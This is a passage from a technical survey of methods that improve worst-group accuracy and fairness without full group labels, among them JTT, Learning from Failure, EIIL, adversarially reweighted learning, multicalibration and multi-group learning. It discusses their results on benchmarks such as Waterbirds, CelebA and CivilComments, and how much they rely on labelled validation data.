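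These apparent false alarms are useful. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. When they used the true labels to upweight only the photographs whose background did not match the bird, it was just 75.9 percent on Waterbirds, and the equivalent experiment on CelebA gave 57.2 percent. JTT works partly by rebalancing a rare label, as well as by finding exceptions to the shortcut.

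In one test, the researchers replaced every photograph in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only to 86 percent. A photograph the first model had classified correctly was almost as useful as one it had misclassified, as long as it showed the same kind of bird on the same kind of background.

A looser swap, which kept the number of matching and mismatched backgrounds the same but ignored the type of bird, did much more damage. Since 77 percent of the photographs with matching backgrounds show landbirds, random replacement swapped many of the waterbirds for landbirds. The swap tests suggest that the reference model works as a rough group labeller and is useful because of the mixture of groups it selects.

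On CivilComments, the mixture had little to do with identity. For all eight identities, enrichment was between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments and below 0.1 for non-toxic ones. The first model had missed most toxic comments, so JTT gave more weight to toxic comments in general. This raised accuracy on the worst of the sixteen identity groups by almost 12 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the two labels, without trying to find groups, does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

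### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (LfF, 2020), an earlier method, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased towards easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first. To create the bias, LfF multiplies each example's influence on the first network by $p^k$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently assigns to the correct label and $k$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The first network therefore learns most from examples it already gets right, which strengthens any shortcut it has learned.

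The weight of an example in training the second network is

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the loss of the biased network on that example and $\ell_D$ is the loss of the second network. Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the second network gives it 0.6. The losses are then 0.11 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.17. If the shortcut points the wrong way and the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the weight rises to 0.72.

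In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, LfF reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0 percent on Waterbirds and 77.2 percent on CelebA, better than CVaR but worse than JTT. On CivilComments it reached 58.8 percent, barely above average-loss training.

As *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) points out, LfF assumes that a bias does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real task. In a chest X-ray experiment in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), for example, the source of an X-ray was correlated in the training data with whether the patient had pneumonia. A model trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognize the source instead, but a model trained to recognize the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's health. A method that looks for easy shortcuts can catch the first model's reliance on the source, but it may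 miss a bias that is harder to learn than the task.

### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

JTT gives more weight to the examples the first model got wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) uses a first model to divide the training data into environments, groups that a learning method treats as separate data sources. Its method, EIIL, then trains a second model whose predictions should mean the same thing in every environment.

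The invariance condition makes this precise. If Φ(x) is the model's internal representation of an input, then for any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ and every value h,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2].$$

Among inputs that look the same to the model, the average correct answer must be the same in both environments. A model that relies on a shortcut breaks this condition if the shortcut is more reliable in one environment.

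Creager and colleagues illustrate this with coloured images of handwritten digits, which a model must classify as low or high. In the dataset's two training environments, colour agrees with the recorded label 80 percent and 90 percent of the time, so for a model that uses only colour, the two sides of the equation differ by 0.1. If we regroup the images by whether colour and label agree, colour is always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, and the difference rises to 1, the largest possible. Requiring a second model to satisfy the condition across these new environments therefore discourages it much more strongly from using colour.

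EIIL looks for such a division without being told about colour. It keeps the reference model fixed and gives each example i a probability $s_i(e)$ of belonging to environment e, with two environments in all. It then adjusts these probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_e \Big\lVert \nabla_w \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{at } w = 1.$$

The factor w rescales the model's output, and the gradient measures how quickly an environment's loss changes with that scale. The gradient is zero when the model's confidence already suits the environment and large when the model is overconfident or underconfident there. Maximizing it therefore produces the two environments in which the reference model's confidence is furthest from its actual accuracy.

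In the second stage, EIIL discards the reference model and trains a new one from scratch on the inferred environments. Training can use either invariant risk minimization (IRM), which adds the same gradient to the loss as a penalty, now to make it small, or group DRO, which treats the environments as its groups. The table gives accuracy in percent, on the worst group for Waterbirds and CivilComments and on the whole test set for the other two datasets.

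| Dataset | Average loss | EIIL | Training with supplied groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1 | 78.8 | not reported |

On the coloured digits, the inferred environments worked slightly better than those supplied with the dataset. No method can be expected to exceed 75 percent accuracy there, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. On Waterbirds, most of the photographs with mismatched backgrounds ended up in the same environment, and average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

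Adult-Confounded is a version of the census income data that the researchers altered to make group membership misleading. In the training data, 94 percent of men and 6 percent of women have high incomes, both among Black people and everyone else. In the test data, these percentages are reversed. A model that guesses income from sex therefore does very badly on the test data, as the model trained on average loss did. Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial reweighting reached 61.3 percent test accuracy.

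EIIL needed both of its stages to do better than that. In a separate set of runs, its accuracy was 79.8 percent with both stages, 69.2 percent without the invariance penalty, and 17.6 percent when the researchers assigned people to environments at random. All the Adult-Confounded results are optimistic, however, because the researchers could try 20 settings for each method on the test data and keep the best.

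### The first model has to fail in the right way

Creager and colleagues also tested what happens when the reference model is better. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the recorded label 85 percent of the time on average. Shape agrees with it only when the label has not been flipped, so the researchers controlled which feature was more useful by changing the share of flipped labels. When the usual 25 percent are flipped, shape agrees with the label 75 percent of the time, and a model trained on average loss relies on colour. When fewer than 10 percent are flipped, shape agrees more than 90 percent of the time, and the model relies on shape instead.

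When more than 20 percent of the labels were flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the supplied environments. Between 10 and 20 percent, it did worse than IRM but better than average-loss training. Below 10 percent, average-loss training did well and EIIL failed. When the researchers replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule that looked only at colour, EIIL did well at every noise level. So EIIL had failed because the reference model relied on shape, the feature that EIIL was supposed to preserve.

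The procedure cannot determine which feature is the shortcut. If the reference model relies on colour, EIIL separates the images by whether colour gave the right label, and the second model learns not to rely on colour. The same steps would teach the second model not to rely on shape if the reference model relied on shape. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, acknowledged that EIIL provides no "free lunch", because it replaces human environment labels with the assumption that the reference model fails under the shifts that matter. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since the data alone cannot identify the environments.

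LfF can go wrong in a similar way. When Creager and colleagues ran it on the coloured digits with k = 0.7, it scored 90 percent on the test data but only 15 percent on the training data. The model had learned to predict the opposite of whatever colour suggested, which works in testing because colour agrees with the label only 10 percent of the time there. With k close to zero, its test accuracy was 30.6 percent. Neither setting produced a model that recognized digits by their shape.

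The first model's weaknesses depend on ordinary engineering decisions. JTT did well on Waterbirds when its reference model trained for 40 to 60 passes over the photographs, and worse with fewer or more. EIIL trained its reference model for a single pass over the same photographs because longer training gave worse results. For both language datasets, Liu and colleagues got the best results by training the reference model with a simpler optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) than they used for the final model.

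On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues tried several learning rates, optimizers and related settings for the reference model, and kept the combination that led to the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also formed environments more simply, by separating the reference model's errors from its correct answers, as JTT does. The selected reference model gave every comment the same label, so its errors were all the comments with the other label, and the two environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. EIIL therefore improved accuracy for the worst identity group without inferring anything about identity.

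The service with four equally large cells of users shows how the first model can select the disadvantaged group. Suppose the losses given earlier are error rates, and we use each of the two candidate models in turn as the reference model. The error sets would have these compositions, in percent:

| Cell | Model 1 as reference | Model 2 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, young | 10 | 18 |
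| Native speakers, old | 40 | 18 |
| Non-native speakers, young | 20 | 32 |
| Non-native speakers, old | 30 | 32 |

With model 1 as the reference, 70 percent of the users in the error set are older, while native and non-native speakers each make up half. With model 2, 64 percent are non-native speakers, and the two age groups are equally represented. JTT would give extra weight to older users in the first case and to non-native speakers in the second. If models 1 and 2 were the same network stopped at different times, the stopping time would determine which group gets extra weight, and a developer might record that time only as a technical setting.

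### Later methods

This table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for EIIL, JTT and four newer methods, which are described below it. XRM and ProME score higher than both older methods on all three datasets. The blur test and the gradient probes score lower than JTT but, like XRM, need no group labels. The results come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Year | Use of human group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
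|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 2021 | choosing settings | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| JTT | 2021 | choosing settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| XRM with group DRO | 2023 | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Blur test | 2026 | none | 80.8 | – | – |
| Gradient probes | 2026 | none | 63.8 | 53.8 | – |
| ProME | 2026 | fitting the last layer and choosing settings | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |

*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) introduced XRM, which trains twin networks on separate halves of the data. Each network learns to imitate the other's confident mistakes on examples the other has not trained on, which makes both rely more heavily on shortcuts. XRM then uses the twins' mistakes to assign every example to an environment. Neither this step nor the choice of settings, which is based on how many mistakes the twins imitate, requires human group labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, group DRO did as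 well with these inferred groups as it had with human labels in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids having to choose when to stop the first model by training it to the end. By then it classifies nearly all the training photographs correctly, but it has memorized the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for them change more easily. Kumar blurs each photograph and flags it if the model's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70 percent of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, 7.3 percent of landbirds on land and 3.5 percent of waterbirds on water.

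Rebalancing the data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when Kumar used the true groups. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one run on one dataset. Kumar also did not test how the amount of blur, a setting of the method, affects the results.

The blur test flagged 462 photographs, 169 of which showed birds on mismatched backgrounds. Most of the rest were landbirds on land, which were almost absent from JTT's error set. Waterbirds on water made up more than half of JTT's error set but less than a tenth of the flagged photographs. Both methods improved accuracy on the worst group, even though they selected nearly opposite kinds of photographs with matching backgrounds.

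The gradient probes in the table correct a finished model without retraining it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports that they raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 percent on Waterbirds and from 43.4 to 53.8 percent on CelebA. The reweighting method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) scored much higher on Waterbirds, reaching 89.8 percent with about 60 labelled reference examples.

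A first model's mistakes are less informative when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tests older methods on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background, so there are no waterbirds on land for any method to upweight. LfF's worst-group accuracy was 61.5 percent on this version, compared with 79.1 percent on the usual one, but this was still better than the 46.4 percent from average-loss training.

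Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) argued in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that inferring groups is sensitive to overfitting and often adds settings that someone must tune. They instead used a limited number of real group labels to retrain only the network's last layer.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has the highest scores in the table, combines the two approaches. It compares each example with the average representation of its own class and that of the other class. The half of the examples that fit their own class least well go in one environment, and the rest go in the other. *ProME* then trains a network to be consistent across the two environments and refits its last layer on validation data with human group labels.

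Their experiments on Waterbirds separate the effects of these steps. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy was 69.0 percent when a separate, frozen model determined the environments and 78.9 percent when the network being trained did. Sorting examples by loss, as older methods do, gave 81.2 percent. Refitting the last layer to groups that people had labelled brought all three versions to between 90.3 and 91.6 percent, nearly eliminating the difference of about ten points that the choice of first model had made.

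## Searching for groups with an adversary

JTT and EIIL set their groups once, based on a first model's mistakes. Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL), the method of Lahoti and colleagues, searches for groups throughout training. A second model, the adversary, learns where the main model's losses are high and raises the weight of the examples there. The developer doesn't name any groups but chooses the adversary's model type and input features, which limit the groups it can find.

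### How the adversary sets the weights

The two models take turns. The learner h predicts labels and adjusts its parameters θ to lower a weighted loss. The adversary f takes an example's features and correct label, returns a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts its own parameters φ to raise the same loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big), \qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

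Without the division, the adversary could raise the loss forever by scaling up all the weights. The added 1 keeps every example in play. If we substitute the weights and divide the sum by n, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \frac{\sum_i f_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

The first term is the average training loss. The second is the mean loss of the group that f selects, where examples can belong to the group partially. ARL therefore minimizes the average loss plus the highest mean loss among the groups that the adversary can represent.

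This formula sets no minimum group size. An adversary that could return 1 for a single example and 0 for all the others would find the example with the highest loss. The adversary's function class, the set of functions it can represent, prevents this. A group is computationally identifiable relative to a function class if some function in that class returns 1 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else.

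Lahoti and colleagues allow the adversary to be any neural network, but a linear one worked best on their small datasets. It takes a weighted sum of the features and the label, then maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. In the service with four cells of users, a linear adversary can single out older native speakers, because only they score highly on both age and language. But it can't single out that group together with young non-native speakers, because no weighted sum is high at two opposite corners of a square and low at the other two. A network with hidden layers could, but Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more expressive adversary may overfit to outliers. A conference reviewer of their paper wondered whether such overfitting explained why the linear version had done best.

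The recorded features matter as much as the function class. Suppose the service records users' ages but nothing that reveals their language, and the adversary does not use the label. On the formula above, model 1 scores 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 and model 2 scores 0.275 + 0.275 = 0.55, so ARL selects model 2. If the service records language but not age, model 1 scores 0.50 and model 2 scores 0.625, so ARL selects model 1.

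### Results on three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, a dataset of law students used to predict who passes the bar exam. They removed race and sex from the data and used them only to evaluate the finished models. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the lowest AUC among the groups defined by race, sex or both.

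| Training method | Uses race and sex | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | no | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Chi-square method, tuned for overall AUC | no | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | no | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Weighting by inverse group size | yes | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Min-Diff | yes | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |

ARL improved on average-loss training by 0.014 on Adult and 0.008 on LSAC. On COMPAS it did worse by 0.016, a larger change than either gain, though the paper describes the result as no notable difference. AUC for the smallest group in COMPAS did rise, from 0.774 to 0.785.

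Lahoti and colleagues argue that the adversary can help a group only if the remaining data reveal who belongs to it. They trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the other features and the label. It predicted race correctly for 90 percent of people in Adult, 94 percent in LSAC and 61 percent in COMPAS, and sex for 84, 58 and 78 percent, respectively.

This support is weaker than it looks. Only about a tenth of the people in Adult are Black, so a rule that called everyone white would also be right about 90 percent of the time. Sex was also harder to predict in LSAC, where ARL helped, than in COMPAS, where it didn't. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels in COMPAS played a part too. Another reviewer of their paper found it surprising and worrying that race was not identifiable from criminal records, given that arrests and prior records are racially biased. The meta-review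 called a clear explanation "of critical importance". Lahoti and colleagues added a footnote to the published paper saying that COMPAS probably contains demographic signals, but that they are too weak to predict the groups well, and that the team had not studied this formally.

The gains on Adult depended on the adversary's inputs. The smallest group was Black women, for whom average-loss training had an AUC of 0.875. An adversary that received only race and sex raised this to 0.879, and adding the label raised it to 0.907. The standard adversary, which received the label and the other features but not race or sex, raised it to 0.942. The adversary also learned to give high weight to all high earners, who make up 23 percent of the data, including those the learner already classified correctly. ARL therefore works partly by rebalancing a rare label, as JTT does. After ARL training, the group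 with the lowest AUC on Adult was white men.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Lahoti and colleagues flipped a growing share of Adult's training labels at random and measured AUC for women on clean test data. The chi-square method, with its minimum group size α set to 0.2, performed about as well as ARL while fewer than 20 percent of the labels were wrong, but its performance dropped sharply above that share. ARL also got worse as noise increased, but random errors are scattered across the data, so a linear adversary cannot easily group them.

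Min-Diff, the last method in the table, penalizes differences between groups in the false positive rate, the share of negative examples that a model wrongly marks as positive. It narrowed those differences, but a gap can narrow without any group becoming better off. On Adult, its worst-group AUC was lower than that of average-loss training, and overall AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.847. On LSAC, it had the best worst-group result of any method.

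*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) reports that its method outperformed ARL on LFWA, a dataset of face photographs. Like ARL, the method trains without protected attributes. It relies on other attributes that correlate with them and aims to reduce disparities between all the groups, whereas ARL aims to help the worst-off one.

### Multicalibration

ARL's idea of computationally identifiable groups comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), in which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues sought a stronger form of calibration. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a probability of, say, 0.7, the outcome happens about 70 percent of the time.

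Calibration within a group can hide poor treatment of some of its members. Suppose a bank has 100 mortgage applicants from a disadvantaged community. Twenty of them would repay with probability 0.9 and the other eighty with probability 0.2, an average of 0.34. If the bank's model assigns 0.34 to all of them, it is perfectly calibrated on the community as a whole, but it underrates the twenty strong applicants by 0.56, and they will probably be denied loans.

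Multicalibration requires approximate calibration on every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of functions can pick out. If the class includes a function that identifies the twenty strong applicants from their records, the model can no longer give everyone 0.34. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest classes such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees. A larger class gives a stronger guarantee, and the groups need not relate to race or sex. They also prove that any predictor can be made multicalibrated without losing accuracy, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

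Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather example to explain why we shouldn't demand accuracy for every possible group. A forecaster gives each of ten days an 80 percent chance of rain in one city and a 20 percent chance in another, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The mayor of the rainy city might complain that the forecast was unfair to its two sunny days, but nobody could have told those days from the rainy ones beforehand, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

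On this reasoning, membership in a protected group should depend only on what the records contain before the outcome is known. But ARL gives its adversary the label, so the adversary can treat "people who turned out to earn more than $50,000" as a group, and it largely did so on the Adult dataset.

### Auditing for hidden subgroups

In the same month, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, described how a classifier can pass a check on each protected attribute while failing badly on combinations of them. Suppose race and sex are independent, each divides the population in half, and a lender approves only Black men and white women:

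| Share approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender could turn away every Black woman and every white man and still approve 50 percent of men, of women, of Black applicants and of white applicants. If everyone deserved a loan, a developer who compared error rates by sex and then by race would find no group worse off than the others.

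Kearns and colleagues propose auditing the classifier on every group that a chosen class of functions can define from the protected attributes. They rule out auditing every possible subset because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They train the classifier through a game in which an auditor looks for the group with the largest violation and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. They tested this on US community crime data with 18 protected attributes, using every group definable by a cut-off on a weighted sum of those attributes. The resulting classifiers approximately equalized false positive rates and still made useful predictions.

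The search can be hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is computationally equivalent to learning a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no rule fits perfectly. In the worst case this is intractable even for simple classes of groups, although ordinary learning methods often work in practice. An audit may therefore find nothing because the search failed.

An important difference between the two 2017 papers and ARL is access to protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues' auditor can use these attributes directly, whereas ARL's adversary can use only information that correlates with them.

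### The price of a richer class

A richer class of functions can identify more groups, but many of those groups will contain very few people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 combinations from a modest list of European categories: three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A dataset of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per combination.

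Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying a group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with a tolerance. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups, which are often the disadvantaged ones. With a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population and still pass.

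The rule can also discourage data collection. If a model is 85 percent accurate overall and 15 percent accurate on a group with 1 percent of the data, the weighted disparity is 0.007, and the model passes. If the developer then collects enough data on that group to raise its share to 2 percent, the weighted disparity becomes 0.014, and the same model fails.

Himmelreich and colleagues would instead require adequate performance for every group and account for uncertainty explicitly. Suppose a model is right about 20 of 25 people in a group, and the required accuracy is 70 percent. Their formula gives a plausible range of roughly 67 to 93 percent. Because that range includes 70 percent, the model passes a test that presumes it fair but fails one that presumes it unfair. Someone still has to choose the required level and decide who bears the burden of proof. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing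 for Fairness* (2025) takes a similar approach, using one test for large groups and a Bayesian one for very small intersections.

### Multi-group learning

Theorists have worked out how much data such guarantees need, mostly under the name of multi-group learning. The aim is a single predictor Q that does nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, states the requirement as

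$$p_g\,\big(L_g(Q) - L_g(h)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and every model } h,$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the population, $L_g$ is a predictor's mean loss on the group, and h ranges over a fixed class of models. This is a different target from worst-group loss. A group whose outcomes nobody can predict has a high loss under every model, so it doesn't dominate training merely because it is hard.

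The group's size still matters because the permitted shortfall within a group is ε divided by its share of the population. At ε = 0.01, a group that makes up half the population may do 0.02 worse than under its own best model, and a group that makes up 2 percent may do 0.5 worse.

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a standard algorithm that treats each pair of a group and a model as an "expert" that is active only for people in the group. The algorithm goes through the training examples in order and shifts weight towards active pairs with low losses. To make a prediction for a new person, it randomly draws one of the pairs active for that person, using the weights averaged over training, and applies that pair's model. The developer therefore needs to know which groups each new person belongs to.

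Their general bound on a group's shortfall grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of models} \times \text{number of groups})}{\text{number of examples} \times \text{group's share}}}.$$

Adding groups has little effect on this measure. With 1,000 models, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the expression by 22 percent. Halving a group's share of the data raises it by 41 percent. Sun and colleagues also show that the same algorithm does much better, without the square root, on groups that meet certain conditions. For example, it is enough that outcomes in the group are never close to a coin toss and that some available model is the best possible predictor there. Other groups keep the slower rate.

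Okoroafor's result covers infinite classes of groups and models, whose richness is measured by their VC dimensions, $d_G$ and $d_H$. A class's VC dimension is the largest number of points that it can divide in every possible way. Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and Okoroafor proves that under mild conditions no method can use fewer, however much computing power it has. To keep the same limit on the shortfall of every group above a minimum size, this method needs four times as much data when that minimum halves. If each person belongs to a limited number of groups that the developer can list, doubling the data is enough.

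*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples when the number of groups may grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The difference disappears when the number of groups is fixed.

### Groups that leave no trace

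More data cannot help a group that the recorded features don't reveal. Suppose some applicants have identical records, but half belong to a group that repays 90 percent of the time and half to a group that repays 50 percent of the time. A prediction of 0.70 for all of them is correct on average for every group that the records can describe, but it is 20 points too low for the first group and 20 points too high for the second. An adversary would find no error before the outcomes were known. Afterwards, it could separate the applicants who repaid from those who didn't, but it couldn't identify the two groups.

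A disadvantaged group in this position gets no protection, however badly the model serves it. Whoever decided what to record has in effect decided who can be protected, perhaps years before anyone trained a model. Lahoti and colleagues concede that without any signal about a group, they cannot say whether their method improves the model for it. They add that a developer who lacks demographic data will struggle to check whether the method worked. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) similarly notes that another method of this kind cannot guarantee fairness for specific demographic groups. Recording group membership is the obvious remedy, but the law may restrict it, and the people concerned may not want it.

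Defenders of the search reply that a fixed list also leaves people out. A list with entries for race and sex would miss the Black women in the lending example, and one with an entry for the disadvantaged community would miss its twenty strong applicants. Drawing on their work at Meta, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) add in *MCGrad* that engineers often don't have a settled list of protected groups, and that the list they do have may change with the law or company policy.

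With their method, MCGrad, engineers specify only the features that matter, such as age and country. The method fits decision trees to those features and the model's current predictions, corrects the predictions wherever the trees show miscalibration, and repeats until the loss on validation data stops improving. Meta now uses it on hundreds of models. In online tests on 27 of them, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24.

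The most relevant evidence for the defenders comes from Tax and colleagues, who used 11 public datasets to measure errors for groups that earlier researchers had specified. MCGrad, which did not receive the list of groups, reduced multicalibration error by 54 percent on average. The method from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which did receive the list, reduced it by 51 percent. In these tests, searching for groups did little or no harm to the listed groups on average. But MCGrad had the features that defined those groups, so the result doesn't show that searching would protect a group that the features don't reveal.

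MCGrad's default settings also restrict the search. Each tree can divide people into at most five regions, and each region must contain at least 160 training examples. Tax and colleagues wanted most engineers to be able to use MCGrad without adjusting it, so they tried different values on 35 of Meta's internal datasets. They kept the combination that reduced multicalibration error most without making any of the original models less accurate.

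## Labelled validation data and partial group labels

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. A developer trains several versions of a model, with different learning rates, stopping times or values of α, and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data labelled by group. JTT and similar methods lose most of their published advantage without this use of group labels.

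### Choosing settings with and without group labels

Liu and colleagues chose settings for CVaR, Learning from Failure (LfF) and JTT by average validation accuracy and, separately, by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
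|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When settings are chosen by average accuracy, JTT loses 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and LfF loses even more. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings this way usually led to longer training and weaker penalties on large parameter values. Both make it easier for a network to fit every training example, and fitting every example also weakened group DRO.

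The researchers used worst-group accuracy to choose the settings for average-loss training too. This baseline scored 72.6 percent on Waterbirds and 47.2 percent on CelebA, better than any method in the table without validation labels. Because the baseline was tuned with those labels, the comparison doesn't show that JTT does harm when they are missing. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists average-loss training at 63.3 and 40.3 percent, figures taken from earlier work that can serve as a rough substitute for a baseline without labels. JTT's scores without validation labels are almost identical to these.

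Even the average-accuracy results on Waterbirds benefited from knowledge of the groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training photographs but 11 percent of the validation photographs, because the dataset's creators put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set. Average accuracy on such a set already penalizes a model that relies on the background, and a developer would build one only if they suspected that models would do so. CelebA's validation set has roughly the same mix as its training set, which may be why choosing by average accuracy hurt results more on that dataset.

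Published tables can omit this use of labels. *SAGE* (2026) lists LfF among the methods that need group labels for validation. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists LfF as needing none, but reports the same scores for it as the table above does for runs with labels.

Lahoti and colleagues held ARL to a stricter standard by choosing its settings without race or sex labels, which may be one reason its gains were small. But they still used those labels in evaluation to judge whether the method succeeded.

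### How many labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tried smaller validation sets. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 84.0 percent with a fifth of the set, 86.9 percent with a tenth and 76.0 percent with a twentieth. A tenth is only 119 photographs, about 13 of them waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set is 993 photographs, about nine of them of blond men, and it gave 82.2 percent, slightly better than the whole set did.

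Nine photographs are too few to measure accuracy well, since each mistake changes the result by about 11 percentage points. They may still be enough to rule out the worst settings on a short list. For CelebA, the researchers tried three combinations of learning rate and penalty, two stopping times, and different numbers of copies.

In experiments on multi-group learning, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that worst-group loss was a useful selection criterion when validation data were plentiful, but with little data it was so noisy that overall loss was often more reliable. Having more groups makes this worse, because the lowest of many noisy accuracies tends to be low by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets with groups defined by object and visual style, suggests using the three worst groups instead of only the worst. With 64 groups, this almost always led to better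 results.

### The groups that benchmarks score

Researchers who use the same dataset usually use the same groups too. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, but the standard comparison groups faces by gender and hair colour. As a result, researchers have spent years tuning methods to work on blond men and much less time on other groups, such as people who wear glasses.

On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues scored models on sixteen groups but trained group DRO on four, which combined all the identities. The version of group DRO in *WILDS* defined its training groups using only mentions of Black people. The two versions' worst-group accuracies differed by 0.3 points, so the choice of training groups mattered little here.

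The choice of which groups to score matters more. With average-loss training, the lowest accuracy among the sixteen groups was 57.4 percent, for toxic comments that mention Christians. Among non-toxic comments, accuracy was lowest for those that mention Black people, at 74.6 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for those that mention Christians. A developer would focus on the toxic comments that mention Christians if worried about missing abuse, or the non-toxic ones that mention Black people if worried about removing harmless comments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) defines only four groups for the same dataset, so "worst-group accuracy" on CivilComments can mean different things in different papers.

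Some of the groups used for evaluation are also tiny. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.6 percent for its method on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, compared with 22.0 percent for average-loss training. The groups are defined by race, sex and whether the X-ray shows a medical finding. The test set has only 54 images without a finding, an average of nine for each of the six combinations of race and sex, so a few patients could determine the result.

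### When some group labels are missing

A developer may have group labels for part of the training data, perhaps because some people declined to give their race or sex. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, assume the worst about everyone else. Their method solves

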